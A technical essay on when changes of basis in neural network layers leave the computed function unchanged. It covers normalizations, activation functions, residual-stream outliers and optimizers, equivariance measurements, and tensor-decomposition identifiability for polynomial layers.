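Batch normalization, common in image networks, by contrast singles out the coordinates. It treats each one separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a batch of inputs. Suppose that R replaces coordinate 5 with a mixture of coordinates 5 and 9. Batch normalization then divides both by the standard deviation of the mixture instead of dividing each by its own. A fixed matrix S can't make up for this, because the ratio of the two original standard deviations changes from batch to batch.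 Such an S exists only when R is monomial.

However, this is true only during training. A finished network normally uses fixed means and standard deviations, so batch normalization multiplies each coordinate by one constant and adds another. We can fold these constants into A and its bias. If no activation function follows, every R in GL(r) is again an allowed change of hidden basis.

### Normalized latents, queries and keys

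Attention layers contain factor pairs that would have all of GL(r) if nothing stood between them, and designers sometimes put a normalization there.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced to save memory, compresses each token's vector into a shorter latent vector and later expands it into keys and values. An RMSNorm acts on the latent vector, so this is a low-rank pair with a normalization in the middle. The RMSNorm's gains fold into the expansion matrices. For a latent vector of 512 numbers, the normalization reduces the gauge freedom from 262,144 dimensions to 130,817. The angle between two tokens' latent vectors is then well defined, unlike in a plain low-rank pair, but the 512 individual numbers are still arbitrary.

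Query-key normalization is more interesting. It divides each query and each key by its length before the attention head compares them. Without gains, the score is a constant times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so any rotation applied to both leaves it unchanged. With gains, the score becomes

N(q)ᵀ D N(k),

where the diagonal matrix D is the product of the queries' gains and the keys' gains. There is no weight matrix between q and k that could absorb a change in D. If we rotate the queries by Q₁ and the keys by Q₂, D has to turn into Q₁DQ₂ᵀ, and the architecture requires this to be diagonal again. When the entries of D are nonzero and all differ in absolute size, only signed permutations manage that. (To see this, multiply the new matrix by its transpose. The result is Q₁D²Q₁ᵀ, which is diagonal only if Q₁ permutes the axes and flips signs, and the same goes for Q₂.)

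The gains in query-key normalization fix the axes, and here the effect is not just an artifact of how the weights are written. The same kind of gain leaves the axes free in the residual stream because the full matrix that follows can absorb it.

The position-dependent rotation of queries and keys adds a further restriction. *QuaRot*, by Ashkboos and colleagues, applies a second rotation to the queries and keys while the model is running, because the position-dependent rotation comes between the weights and this second rotation and prevents it from being built into them.

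### Why residual coordinates look special anyway

The stream's coordinates don't all look alike in trained models, as they should if one could rotate the stream freely. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B is unusually large for most tokens, whatever the text. On the first token, coordinates 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1000. They found similar patterns in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS.

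Outliers don't require LayerNorm's slight dependence on the basis, since Elhage and colleagues still found them after replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single gain. They measured the outliers by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, and a few huge coordinates make it much larger.

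They then trained two models with added rotations. In the first, a fixed random rotation separated the residual stream from the coordinates in which the blocks compute. In the second, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own random rotation. Both models learned as well as a normal one, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the first model's blocks shared, but nearly vanished in the second model. So outliers seem to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates, but the model doesn't need them. Elhage and colleagues took these results as strong evidence against rounding errors as the cause, which left Adam as the main remaining candidate.

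Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion on small GPT-2 models in *From Attention to Activation*. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's update separately. It was about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps rotate along with the weights. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the SGD model also learned most slowly and ended with the worst predictions, and perhaps outliers only appear in models that are good enough.

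A second experiment, by Kaul and colleagues, addresses this problem with OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rescales in randomly rotated coordinates. It should be as fast as Adam without being biased toward the axes in which the weights are stored. Combined with a small change to attention, it reduced the kurtosis from 1657 to 3.1, and the models performed as well as before. I think this is good evidence that Adam puts the outliers on the axes, at least in models of this size.

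The gains don't seem to be necessary for outliers to appear. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared several normalizations in models of 130 million parameters. Outliers appeared with every normalization, and the version without trainable gains had the highest kurtosis.

Gains may matter more without Adam. Muon, a newer optimizer, replaces each update matrix UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition) with UVᵀ. If the weights rotate, this update rotates with them, so Muon has no preferred axes. Yet Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that switching to Muon alone did not remove the outliers. They also had to use a single gain per normalization and add a trainable matrix next to the embeddings, because they still trained the embeddings with Adam. With all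 three changes, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon. If Adam were the only reason residual axes stand out, the axes in these models should stand out much less. But Muon is usually combined with AdamW, a close variant of Adam, which trains the embeddings, output matrices and scalar parameters. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this could be enough to bring the outliers back.

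Papers also disagree about whether outliers do anything useful. *S2D* (2026) describes their extreme size as a preventable by-product of AdamW. Qiu and colleagues think outliers serve to control the size of the other coordinates. Suppose the ordinary coordinates together have length 3 and an outlier has the value 4. The whole vector then has length 5, and the ordinary part has length 0.6 after normalization. If the outlier grows to 40, the ordinary part shrinks to 0.07. The outlier itself contributes little to the next matrix's input, because its gain is tiny (0.006 in one example, where the average gain is 1).

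Their experiments with 2-billion-parameter models support this. Capping activations at 1000 raised the loss slightly, and capping them at 100 made training fail. Replacing the normalization with an elementwise function cut the largest activation from 6000 to 73, but the loss rose by about 0.25. When they instead added a small learned gate that could do the rescaling directly, the largest activation fell from 2800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly.

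The two views are compatible. Rescaling requires a large component in some fixed direction, but it can be any direction, since N depends only on the total length. Adam can explain why that direction lies along a coordinate axis. A kurtosis near 3 doesn't show that a model has stopped rescaling in this way, because a large component spread evenly over thousands of coordinates wouldn't be an outlier in any of them.

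## An elementwise activation between two factors

Dividing a vector by its length is nonlinear, but it leaves every rotation of the inner space free. The activation functions in an MLP are also nonlinear, but they act elementwise, meaning φ(z) = (σ(z₁), …, σ(zᵣ)) for some scalar function σ. This form rules out any mixing of coordinates, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Why mixing fails

Suppose that R passes the test, so that φ(Rz) = Sφ(z) for every z. Row i of this equation is

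σ(Rᵢ₁z₁ + … + Rᵢᵣzᵣ) = Sᵢ₁σ(z₁) + … + Sᵢᵣσ(zᵣ).

Each term on the right contains only one of the inputs. Assume for now that σ has two derivatives, and differentiate both sides with respect to one input, z_p, and then with respect to a different one, z_q. The first step removes every term on the right except the one with z_p, and the second step removes that one as well. On the left, the chain rule gives

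R_ip R_iq σ″(Rᵢ₁z₁ + … + Rᵢᵣzᵣ) = 0 for every z.

If R_ip and R_iq were both nonzero, we could give the sum inside σ″ any value by changing z_p alone. Then σ″ would be zero everywhere, and σ would be an affine function ct + d. So for any other σ, each row of R has at most one nonzero entry. Since R is invertible, no row is all zeros and no two rows have their nonzero entries in the same column, so R is monomial.

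One row is enough for the argument. A change of basis fails even if it leaves 999 neurons alone and only adds some nonzero multiple of neuron 9 to neuron 5, however small.

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and everywhere else its second derivative is zero, so this version of the proof doesn't cover it. Godfrey and colleagues get by with one derivative. Differentiating row i with respect to z_j gives

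R_ij σ′(Rᵢ₁z₁ + … + Rᵢᵣzᵣ) = S_ij σ′(z_j).

If R_ij ≠ 0 and we hold z_j at a value where σ′(z_j) ≠ 0, the right side is a fixed number. If the row had a second nonzero entry, varying the corresponding input would move the argument on the left along the whole real line, so σ′ would have to be constant. But ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the row has only one nonzero entry. σ′ is undefined at the kink, but the inputs that put a coordinate of z or Rz there form a finite number of hyperplanes, which we can avoid.

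Godfrey and colleagues remark in a footnote that they probably don't need differentiability. That's right for continuous σ, because differences can replace the derivatives. Set all inputs except z_p and z_q to zero. The right side is then a function of z_p plus a function of z_q, and if both entries of R are nonzero, this forces

σ(s + t) = σ(s) + σ(t) − σ(0) for all s and t.

The only continuous solutions are again the affine functions. For ReLU, s = 1 and t = −1 make the left side 0 and the right side 1.

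(The affine functions are a real exception, even the ones that aren't linear. If σ(t) = t + 1, every R that maps the all-ones vector to itself passes, and most of these matrices mix.)

### Which scalings remain

Let a be the only nonzero entry in some row of R. The left side of that row's equation depends on a single input, so S can have only one nonzero entry there too, in the same place. Call it b. All that remains is an equation in one variable:

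σ(at) = bσ(t) for every t.

A permutation has a = b = 1 in every row and always passes. The other solutions depend on σ:

| Activation | Which R survive | Allowed a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (identity) | all of GL(r) | – | – |
| sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | permutations | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | permutations with sign flips | 1 or −1 | a |
| ReLU, LeakyReLU | permutations with positive scalings | any a > 0 | a |
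| power tᵈ, d ≥ 2 | permutations with nonzero scalings | any a ≠ 0 | aᵈ |

One can check each entry by hand.

The sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) equals ½ at t = 0, so ½ = b/2 and b = 1. Because σ is strictly increasing, σ(at) = σ(t) then requires a = 1.

GELU is tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Dividing the equation by t gives aΦ(at) = bΦ(t), and letting t go to zero gives a/2 = b/2, so a = b. The equation then reduces to Φ(at) = Φ(t), and again a = 1. The same steps work for SiLU, with the sigmoid in place of Φ.

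Godfrey and colleagues' table doesn't include tanh. Tanh tends to 1 or −1 for large inputs, so b must be 1 or −1. Because tanh is odd, the equation becomes tanh(at) = tanh(bt), so a = b.

For ReLU, any positive a works with b = a. A negative a fails at t = −1, where the left side is positive and the right side is zero. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope s instead of setting them to zero. If a is negative, the inputs 1 and −1 give b = sa and a = sb, so a = s²a. This holds only if s = 1, which makes the activation the identity, or s = −1, which makes it the absolute value. The usual slopes between 0 and 1 therefore allow the same matrices as ReLU.

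For powers, (at)ᵈ = aᵈtᵈ settles the matter. (A sum of squares with equal weights also has the rotations mentioned earlier, but only for those particular output weights.)

Few activations allow a continuous range of scales. If σ allows every positive scale a, then σ(t) must be a multiple of tᵖ for positive t and a multiple of |t|ᵖ for negative t, with the same exponent p. ReLU has p = 1, with multiple 1 for positive t and 0 for negative t. Most smooth activations don't have this form.

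*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) makes the same distinction for transformers. Doubling the first matrix of a ReLU MLP and halving the second leaves the function unchanged, but doing the same in a GELU MLP does not. The paper also shows that such rescaling can affect training even when it preserves the function. The experiment used a model with 123.8 million parameters and rescaled matrix pairs in attention and a gated MLP, rather than a ReLU MLP. The validation loss barely changed when training resumed, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher. The usual optimizers don't adjust their steps to the new scales, so two copies of the same function diverge during training.

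### What biases and extra neurons add

The table is for layers without an output bias. If the second factor comes with one, the sigmoid gains sign flips, since

sigmoid(−t) = 1 − sigmoid(t).

Because sigmoid(−t) = 1 − sigmoid(t), we can negate a sigmoid neuron's input weights, input bias and output weights without changing the network's function, as long as we add the original output weights to the output bias. The sigmoid therefore has the same sign freedom as tanh, since sigmoid(t) = (1 + tanh(t/2))/2.

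Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, work with a broader notion of symmetry that includes such cases. They look for shifted and scaled copies of σ whose weighted sum is constant. For tanh, tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0 is one. A more surprising example is the clipped ReLU, which cuts off its input below 0 and above 1:

σ(t) = ½σ(2t) + ½σ(2t − 1).

This identity lets us replace one neuron with two, and we can repeat this on the new neurons indefinitely. No matrix R describes the replacement, because it changes the number of neurons.

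Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that any two tanh networks that compute the same function can be converted into each other using the symmetries of tanh, so tanh has no hidden freedom of this kind. A single hidden layer is therefore identifiable if every neuron has nonzero input and output weights and no two neurons share the same input weights and bias up to sign. The four-neuron ReLU example has no tanh counterpart because tanh neurons with opposite input weights and biases have the same output up to sign. The four neurons reduce to two, which are determined by the function the layer computes.

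### The coordinate rays

Godfrey and colleagues prove that ReLU's group consists of exactly the matrices that permute the r rays running from zero along the positive coordinate axes.

A permutation with positive scalings maps each positive coordinate ray onto a positive coordinate ray. Conversely, if R has this property, then each column of R is a positive multiple of a coordinate vector. Since R is invertible, different columns are multiples of different coordinate vectors.

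The second half of the theorem recovers the axes from the group. Suppose every matrix in ReLU's group maps some finite set of rays to itself. The set can't contain the ray through (1, 1), because stretching the first coordinate by t sends that ray to the ray through (t, 1), which is different for each t. The same argument rules out the ray through any vector with at least two nonzero entries. So every ray in the set lies along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction.

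Godfrey and colleagues call both the statement and the proof elementary, and are interested in the result as a possible justification for studying neurons one at a time. I think it shows well that the axes follow from the operation rather than from a notational convention. But the second half depends heavily on ReLU's free scales. GELU allows only permutations, which can send the ray through (1, 1, 0, …, 0) to only finitely many others. So GELU's group preserves many finite sets of rays, although GELU's coordinates are more firmly fixed than ReLU's. The sum of neurons 5 and 9 is also well defined in a GELU layer, whereas in a ReLU layer it changes with the arbitrary scales of the two neurons.

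### Nonlinear activations that keep rotations

Nonlinearity by itself doesn't fix any axes. Consider an activation that changes only the length of a vector:

φ(z) = h(|z|) z/|z|,

where h is any function of the length. An orthogonal R preserves lengths, so φ(Rz) = h(|z|) Rz/|z| = Rφ(z), and every rotation and reflection passes. This is true no matter how nonlinear h is. The normalization N is the case where h is constant.

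Lim and colleagues went in the opposite direction with an activation called FiGLU, which multiplies each coordinate of z by the matching coordinate of sigmoid(Fz), where F is a fixed random matrix. Each output coordinate depends on all the inputs, and relabeling the neurons would require relabeling F too, which training can't do. They prove that, with probability 1, no permutation or rescaling of the neurons passes through FiGLU. Ordinary activations rule out mixing because they act on each coordinate separately, but they let permutations through because they apply the same function to every coordinate.

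### Changing the basis of a trained layer

In Godfrey and colleagues' retraining experiment on CIFAR-10, a monomial change to one layer did much less damage than an orthogonal one. For the monomial changes, they combined a random permutation with positive scales drawn from a lognormal distribution. For the orthogonal ones, they took the orthogonal part of a random Gaussian matrix. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

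They left out batch normalization, which they used in their other experiments with this architecture. It would have complicated the comparison because batch normalization before the ReLU undoes any positive rescaling of the preceding weights.

After a monomial change, retraining only has to find the inverse matrix to repair the network perfectly. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the damage from a rotation is permanent, because 50 epochs may not be enough to relearn the task from unfamiliar features.

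In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues joined the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another, with a trainable matrix in between. With no restrictions on the matrix, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals (91.3%). When the matrix had to be a permutation with positive scalings, the network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. Rank-one matrices did significantly worse than these scaled permutations, despite having almost twice as many free parameters.

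So relabeling and rescaling account for much of the difference between two networks of this kind, but not all of it. The remaining difference is consistent with the earlier finding that separately trained networks don't converge on the same neurons.

### How strongly an activation breaks the symmetry

Whether R passes has a yes-or-no answer, and the answer can be misleading. LeakyReLU with slope 0.9 has the same group as ReLU, but it is almost the identity. We can write it as

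σ(t) = (1 + s)/2 · t + (1 − s)/2 · |t|.

The first part lets every R through, and only the second part resists. At s = 0.9 the coefficients are 0.95 and 0.05.

How strongly GELU resists a change of basis depends on the size of its inputs. Near zero, GELU(t) is about t/2 + 0.4t². The squared term is 8% of the linear one at t = 0.1 and less than 1% at t = 0.01, so a GELU layer whose inputs all stay very small behaves almost like a plain low-rank pair. For very large inputs, GELU behaves like ReLU, and positive scalings pass through it almost unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues compared GELU(λX) with λ GELU(X) for a standard normal X. As λ grows, the typical gap approaches 0.127λ, which is about a fifth of the typical size of λ GELU(X). The gap is larger relative to λ GELU(X) when the input shrinks. It approaches 64% of that typical size as λ goes to zero, because GELU(λX) becomes linear in X.

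*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* measures how far an activation is from commuting with rotations. Its *equivariance error* is

E|φ(Rz) − Rφ(z)|² / E|φ(z)|²,

where E stands for the average over random orthogonal matrices R and over the vectors z that reach the activation in a trained network. An error of 1 means that the discrepancy is as large as the output itself.

The networks have 16 layers of width 256 and classify handwritten digits. Each layer computes h + φ(Wh), with no second factor after the activation. The paper relates the equivariance error to *geometric continuity*, the average absolute cosine between the input directions that neighbouring layers' weight matrices amplify most. High continuity suggests that the layers share a coordinate system.

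For LeakyReLU, we can work out what the error would be if positive and negative inputs were equally common and equally large. It is (1 − s)²/(1 + s²). The table compares this with the measurements:

| Activation | Error for symmetric inputs | Measured error | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| LeakyReLU, slope 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| LeakyReLU, slope 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.066 | 0.19 |
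| LeakyReLU, slope 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.271 | 0.53 |
| LeakyReLU, slope 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| LeakyReLU, slope 0.1 | 0.80 | 8.76 | 0.91 |
| ReLU | 1 | 193 | 0.96 |
| tanh | – | 0.635 | 0.85 |
| GELU | – | 206 | 0.96 |

All five LeakyReLU networks have the same group, but their continuity ranges from 0.19 to 0.91. The paper concludes that the group is too coarse a description and that the size of the error matters. Across 12 nonlinear activations, the rank correlation between error and continuity was 0.89. Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, since the tanh network had 97.0% accuracy and a continuity of 0.85, while the LeakyReLU network with slope 0.7 had 96.5% accuracy and a continuity of 0.19.

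The difference between errors of 8.76 and 193 reflects how rarely the neurons fire more than how well their axes are fixed. For ReLU, the error is exactly E|z|² divided by 2E|φ(z)|², so a value of 193 means that positive entries contribute only about 0.26% of the squared length of z. The neurons are almost always off. A random rotation gives z about as many positive entries as negative ones, so the rotated output is much larger than the original. ReLU's error also ranged from 131 to 232 over three training runs, while its continuity hardly changed.

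The error also compares φ(Rz) only with Rφ(z), whereas the test for gauge freedom allows Sφ(z) for any S. Multiplying each coordinate by its own fixed number is linear, so every R passes that test, but this operation had an error of 0.188 in the experiment. Using R on both sides is natural for these networks because the activation's output goes straight into the residual stream, and no second factor can absorb an S.

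For a layer that has a second factor, it makes more sense to ask how well the best S does. There is a simple answer if the inputs to the activation are independent standard normal variables, the rotation is random, and the dimension is high. With the best S and a constant offset, the share of the variance of φ(Rz) that Sφ(z) reproduces is

(m²/V)²,

where m is the average slope of σ and V is the variance of its output. For ReLU, m = 0.5 and V = 0.341, so the share is 54%. It is 92% for LeakyReLU with slope 0.5, and 99.8% with slope 0.9. For GELU it is 52%, but it rises to 98% if the inputs are a tenth as large. By this measure, a random rotation does serious damage to a ReLU layer and almost none to a LeakyReLU layer with slope 0.9, even though neither layer allows it exactly.

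### Why weak resistance matters in training

A change of basis that doesn't affect the function doesn't affect the loss either, so fitting the data doesn't correct the weights if they drift along it. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* followed this drift in a network without activations that started from tiny weights. After one epoch, neighbouring layers were almost perfectly aligned, with a continuity of 0.99. By epoch 15, continuity had fallen to about 0.19, and the main direction of each layer had turned by 83 to 90 degrees. With ReLU, the directions turned together and by only 15 to 31 degrees.

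Adam's rescaling of the gradient caused the drift. The gradient has no component along the directions that leave the function unchanged, but 38 to 86% of the length of Adam's updates lay along them. Removing this part from every update kept continuity between 0.83 and 0.93, while it fell to 0.16 in the unmodified network. This is convincing evidence that drift causes the collapse, although it comes from single runs of a small network.

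With an activation between the factors, rotating the inner space by a small angle θ raises the loss by about κθ²/2, where κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A weak nonlinearity gives a small κ, so Adam can make the weights drift further before the loss gradient stops them.

The paper also tried a length-only activation, z/|z|, to separate nonlinearity from the breaking of rotations. Continuity was 0.435, compared with 0.911 for LeakyReLU with slope 0.1, which is about equally nonlinear in the sense of how badly a linear function fits it. (An earlier attempt had used z·tanh(|z|). At the lengths that occurred in the network, between about 5 and 41, tanh is practically 1, so this supposedly nonlinear activation was the identity.)

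This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. In a network of the form h + φ(Wh), any nonlinear φ prevents neighbouring layers from rotating relative to each other, because the unchanged copy of h can't be rotated in two different ways at once. A length-only activation leaves only a rotation common to all layers, which doesn't affect continuity. The paper's measurements show that the weights followed the accumulated gradients as closely as with slope 0.1, but the gradients were less consistent from layer to layer. So something other than rotation drift seems to have lowered the continuity. This doesn't affect the algebra for length-only activations.

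An intervention on a small transformer is closer to the two-factor layers of interest here. The value and output matrices of an attention head normally form a plain low-rank pair. Putting a SiLU after the value matrix raised the continuity of its output directions from 0.04 to 0.47. Perplexity went from 42.25 to 42.36, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. An activation thus appears able to fix the basis of such a pair with almost no increase in perplexity, at least in a model with 34 million parameters.

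### Estimating a basis from finite data

Anyone who has the weights of a LeakyReLU layer can identify its axes exactly, whatever the slope. A weak nonlinearity does change how much the data influenced those axes.

Go back to the layer in the plane that we rotated by 45 degrees, now with a LeakyReLU. On the input (0, 1), the unrotated layer gives (0, 1) and the rotated one gives

((1 − s)/2, (1 + s)/2).

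For ReLU this is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 away from the right answer. For slope 0.9 it is (0.05, 0.95), which is 0.07 away. Suppose we observe outputs with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. For ReLU, a single observation separates the two layers by seven standard deviations. To separate them equally well, we need to average 100 observations for slope 0.9 and 10,000 for slope 0.99. The number of observations needed grows like 1/(1 − s)², where s is the slope.

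If rotating the hidden basis by a small angle θ changes the outputs by a mean square of cθ², and the noise has standard deviation τ, then n observations determine the angle to within roughly τ/√(nc). An exact symmetry has c = 0, so no amount of data determines θ. A near-symmetry has a small positive c, so the basis is identifiable in principle, but a realistic dataset may leave a wide range of angles that fit about equally well. The angle that training reaches then depends on the initialization, regularization and optimizer. Training the same architecture on a fresh sample could give different neurons but nearly the same function.

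Sometimes two bases fit the data equally well, even without noise. Suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons and both receive inputs between 1 and 2 on all available data, so ReLU leaves these inputs unchanged. Subtracting 0.4 times the second neuron's input from the first's gives a number between 0.2 and 1.6. This is still positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged too, and the next factor can undo the subtraction exactly. The mixing would change the layer's output elsewhere on the plane, but it doesn't on this data. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two bases, because that requires inputs that push a neuron below zero.

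Identifiability theorems assume that we know the function everywhere, so they don't cover this situation. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that requiring two networks to agree only on a finite sample can only enlarge the set of solutions. For a ReLU layer, we can at least check how often each neuron's input changes sign on real data. If two neurons never switch off, a slightly sheared pair can fit the data equally well.

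## Power activations and polynomial networks

Consider a layer with two inputs, two inner coordinates and one output. The first factor is the identity, φ squares each coordinate, and the second factor adds the squares:

f(x) = x₁² + x₂².

Squaring is an elementwise activation, so no mixing matrix passes the test on φ. But we can rotate this particular layer's two units by any angle θ without even touching the second factor:

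(cos θ x₁ − sin θ x₂)² + (sin θ x₁ + cos θ x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

Someone who knew this squared length for every input still couldn't tell whether the units are x₁ and x₂ or another perpendicular pair of directions.

Adding a second output, x₁² − x₂², that uses the same two units removes this freedom. Up to order and scale, x₁ and x₂ are the only two units whose squares can produce both outputs.

### One quadratic form or several

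A layer of squares with one output computes a quadratic form, xᵀMx, where M is a symmetric matrix. If aᵢ is the weight vector of unit i and bᵢ is its output weight, then

M = b₁a₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂a₂ᵀ + … = Aᵀ diag(b) A.

The function determines M, because the entries of M are the coefficients of the polynomial, but M doesn't determine A and b. For example, completing the square in x₁ turns x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 5x₂² into (x₁ + 2x₂)² + x₂², while completing it in x₂ gives 5(x₂ + 0.4x₁)² + 0.2x₁².

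To describe all the solutions, scale the units so that every output weight is 1 or −1, and suppose that the rows of A are linearly independent. The number of plus signs p and the number of minus signs q are then the same in every solution of this width (Sylvester's law of inertia). The changes of basis that leave the function alone are the matrices R with

RᵀJR = J,

where J is the diagonal matrix of the p plus signs and q minus signs. They form the indefinite orthogonal group O(p, q). If all the signs agree, this is the ordinary orthogonal group. If they don't, it contains matrices that stretch as well as turn. For example,

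((5x₁ + 3x₂)/4)² − ((3x₁ + 5x₂)/4)² = x₁² − x₂²,

and the same identity holds with cosh t and sinh t in place of 5/4 and 3/4, for every t. (With three plus signs and one minus sign, these are the Lorentz transformations of special relativity.)

O(p, q) has the same dimension as the ordinary orthogonal group, but its matrices can have arbitrarily large entries. At t = 5, the square of each unit is about 5500(x₁ + x₂)², while the difference between the squares is still x₁² − x₂². Deleting a unit can therefore have an effect of almost any size, as can deleting a component of a low-rank pair, whereas the effect is bounded when all signs are equal.

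A second output gives a second matrix with the same A:

M₁ = Aᵀ diag(b₁) A and M₂ = Aᵀ diag(b₂) A,

where b₁ and b₂ are now the rows of B. If A is square and invertible and the first output gives no unit zero weight, then

M₁⁻¹M₂ = A⁻¹ diag(b₂/b₁) A,

with the division done entry by entry. This is an eigenvalue decomposition. The columns of A⁻¹ are the eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are the ratios between each unit's two output weights. If all the ratios differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to scale, and so A is unique up to the order and scale of its rows. In the example the ratios are 1 and −1.

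A second output of 3x₁² + 3x₂² would still allow every rotation, because both ratios would be 3. Fixing the basis requires that no two units feed the outputs in the same proportions.

A higher power can fix the units even with a single output. Write c and s for cos θ and sin θ, and rotate the units of x₁³ + x₂³. The result contains the terms

3cs(s − c) x₁²x₂ + 3cs(s + c) x₁x₂²,

which both vanish only if c or s is zero. So no rotation works except by a multiple of 90 degrees.

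### Kruskal's theorem

Both observations are cases of one theorem about tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. (Papers on polynomial networks use r for the power, so in this section r is the exponent, and d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of inputs, inner coordinates and outputs.)

Stack the matrices M₁, M₂ and so on, one for each output. This gives an array with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. For a general power r, the coefficients of B(Ax)ʳ form an array with r + 1 indices,

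T = b₁ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ a₁ + … + b_{d₁} ⊗ a_{d₁} ⊗ … ⊗ a_{d₁},

where bᵢ is now the i-th column of B and each aᵢ appears r times. The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, whose entries are the products of one entry from each vector. Each term is a tensor of rank one.

A *CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition* expresses a tensor as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible. The layer's decomposition is partially symmetric because all the vectors in each term except the first are equal. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the polynomial and the tensor determine each other, so the layer's units are unique exactly when the partially symmetric decomposition is.

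Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, review why the number of indices matters. A matrix has two indices and can be written as a sum of rank-one terms in infinitely many ways, which is the freedom of the low-rank pair. With three or more indices, the decomposition is unique under mild conditions. The single-output layer of squares lacks this uniqueness because its output index takes only one value, which makes its tensor a matrix. The forced symmetry of that matrix only reduces the freedom from GL(d₁) to O(p, q). Adding a second output, or using cubes instead of squares, gives the tensor a third index that takes more than one value.

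Kruskal gave the earliest conditions. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. The matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has Kruskal rank 2. Replacing (1, 1) with (2, 0) leaves the ordinary rank at 2 but lowers the Kruskal rank to 1, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) are parallel.

Suppose that a tensor with s indices is a sum of d₁ rank-one terms. Collect the first vectors of all the terms into one matrix, the second vectors into another, and so on. The theorem says that the decomposition is unique up to permutation and scaling if the Kruskal ranks of these s matrices add up to at least

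2d₁ + s − 1.

In the example with two outputs, the three matrices each have Kruskal rank 2, so their Kruskal ranks sum to exactly the required 6.

In a power layer, the matrix B appears once and Aᵀ appears r times, so the condition is

krank(B) + r · krank(Aᵀ) ≥ 2d₁ + r.

For almost all matrices, the Kruskal rank is simply the smaller of the two dimensions. "Almost all" means all except a set of measure zero, so that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution qualify with probability 1. Such weights are called *generic*. Usevich and colleagues solve the inequality for r and conclude that a layer with at least two inputs and two units is identifiable for generic weights if r ≥ 2 and

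r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

| Widths (d₀, d₁, d₂) | Right-hand side | Smallest power that passes |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 2) | (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2 | 2 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 | 3 |
| (512, 2048, 512) | (4096 − 512)/(512 − 1) ≈ 7.01 | 8 |

For widths (3, 2, 1), the squaring activation fails the condition, and the units are not unique because an O(2) or O(1, 1) symmetry remains. The failure in the last row doesn't establish non-uniqueness, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a layer that fails it may well be identifiable.

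Usevich and colleagues say that their condition isn't the best possible and mention stronger theorems. One of these guarantees generic uniqueness for square activations with up to d₀(d₀ − 1)/2 units, provided there are at least as many outputs as units. For widths (512, 2048, 2048), the simple condition requires fifth powers, but the stronger theorem allows squares because the 2048 units are below its limit of 130,816.

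The space that the outputs span helps explain the stronger theorem. With enough outputs, it is the same as the space spanned by the squares of the units, so the only other candidates for the units are linear functions whose squares also lie in that space. A generic space of this kind contains no other such squares unless its dimension is very large.

The (512, 2048, 512) layer has fewer outputs than units, so this argument doesn't cover it directly. But squares very probably suffice there too. According to Borsoi and colleagues, ordinary 512 by 512 by 512 tensors have generically unique decompositions with up to about 87,000 terms, and this layer needs only 2048. (That theorem is for tensors without forced symmetry, so it isn't a proof.)

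### Too many units, and parallel ones

With squares, uniqueness is impossible when

d₁ > d₀(d₀ + 1)/2.

The right-hand side is the number of different products xᵢxⱼ. If there are more units than that, their squares have to be linearly dependent. For two inputs the limit is 3, and four units can satisfy, for example,

2x₁² + 2x₂² − (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 0.

Adding any multiple of these four coefficients to the output weights then leaves the function unchanged. For 512 inputs the limit is 131,328 units, so a layer of width 2048 is far below it. Higher powers allow more units because there are more products.

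Being below the limit doesn't guarantee uniqueness either. With two inputs and three units, the squares of any three non-parallel directions span all the quadratic forms in x₁ and x₂, so any three such directions can produce any set of outputs.

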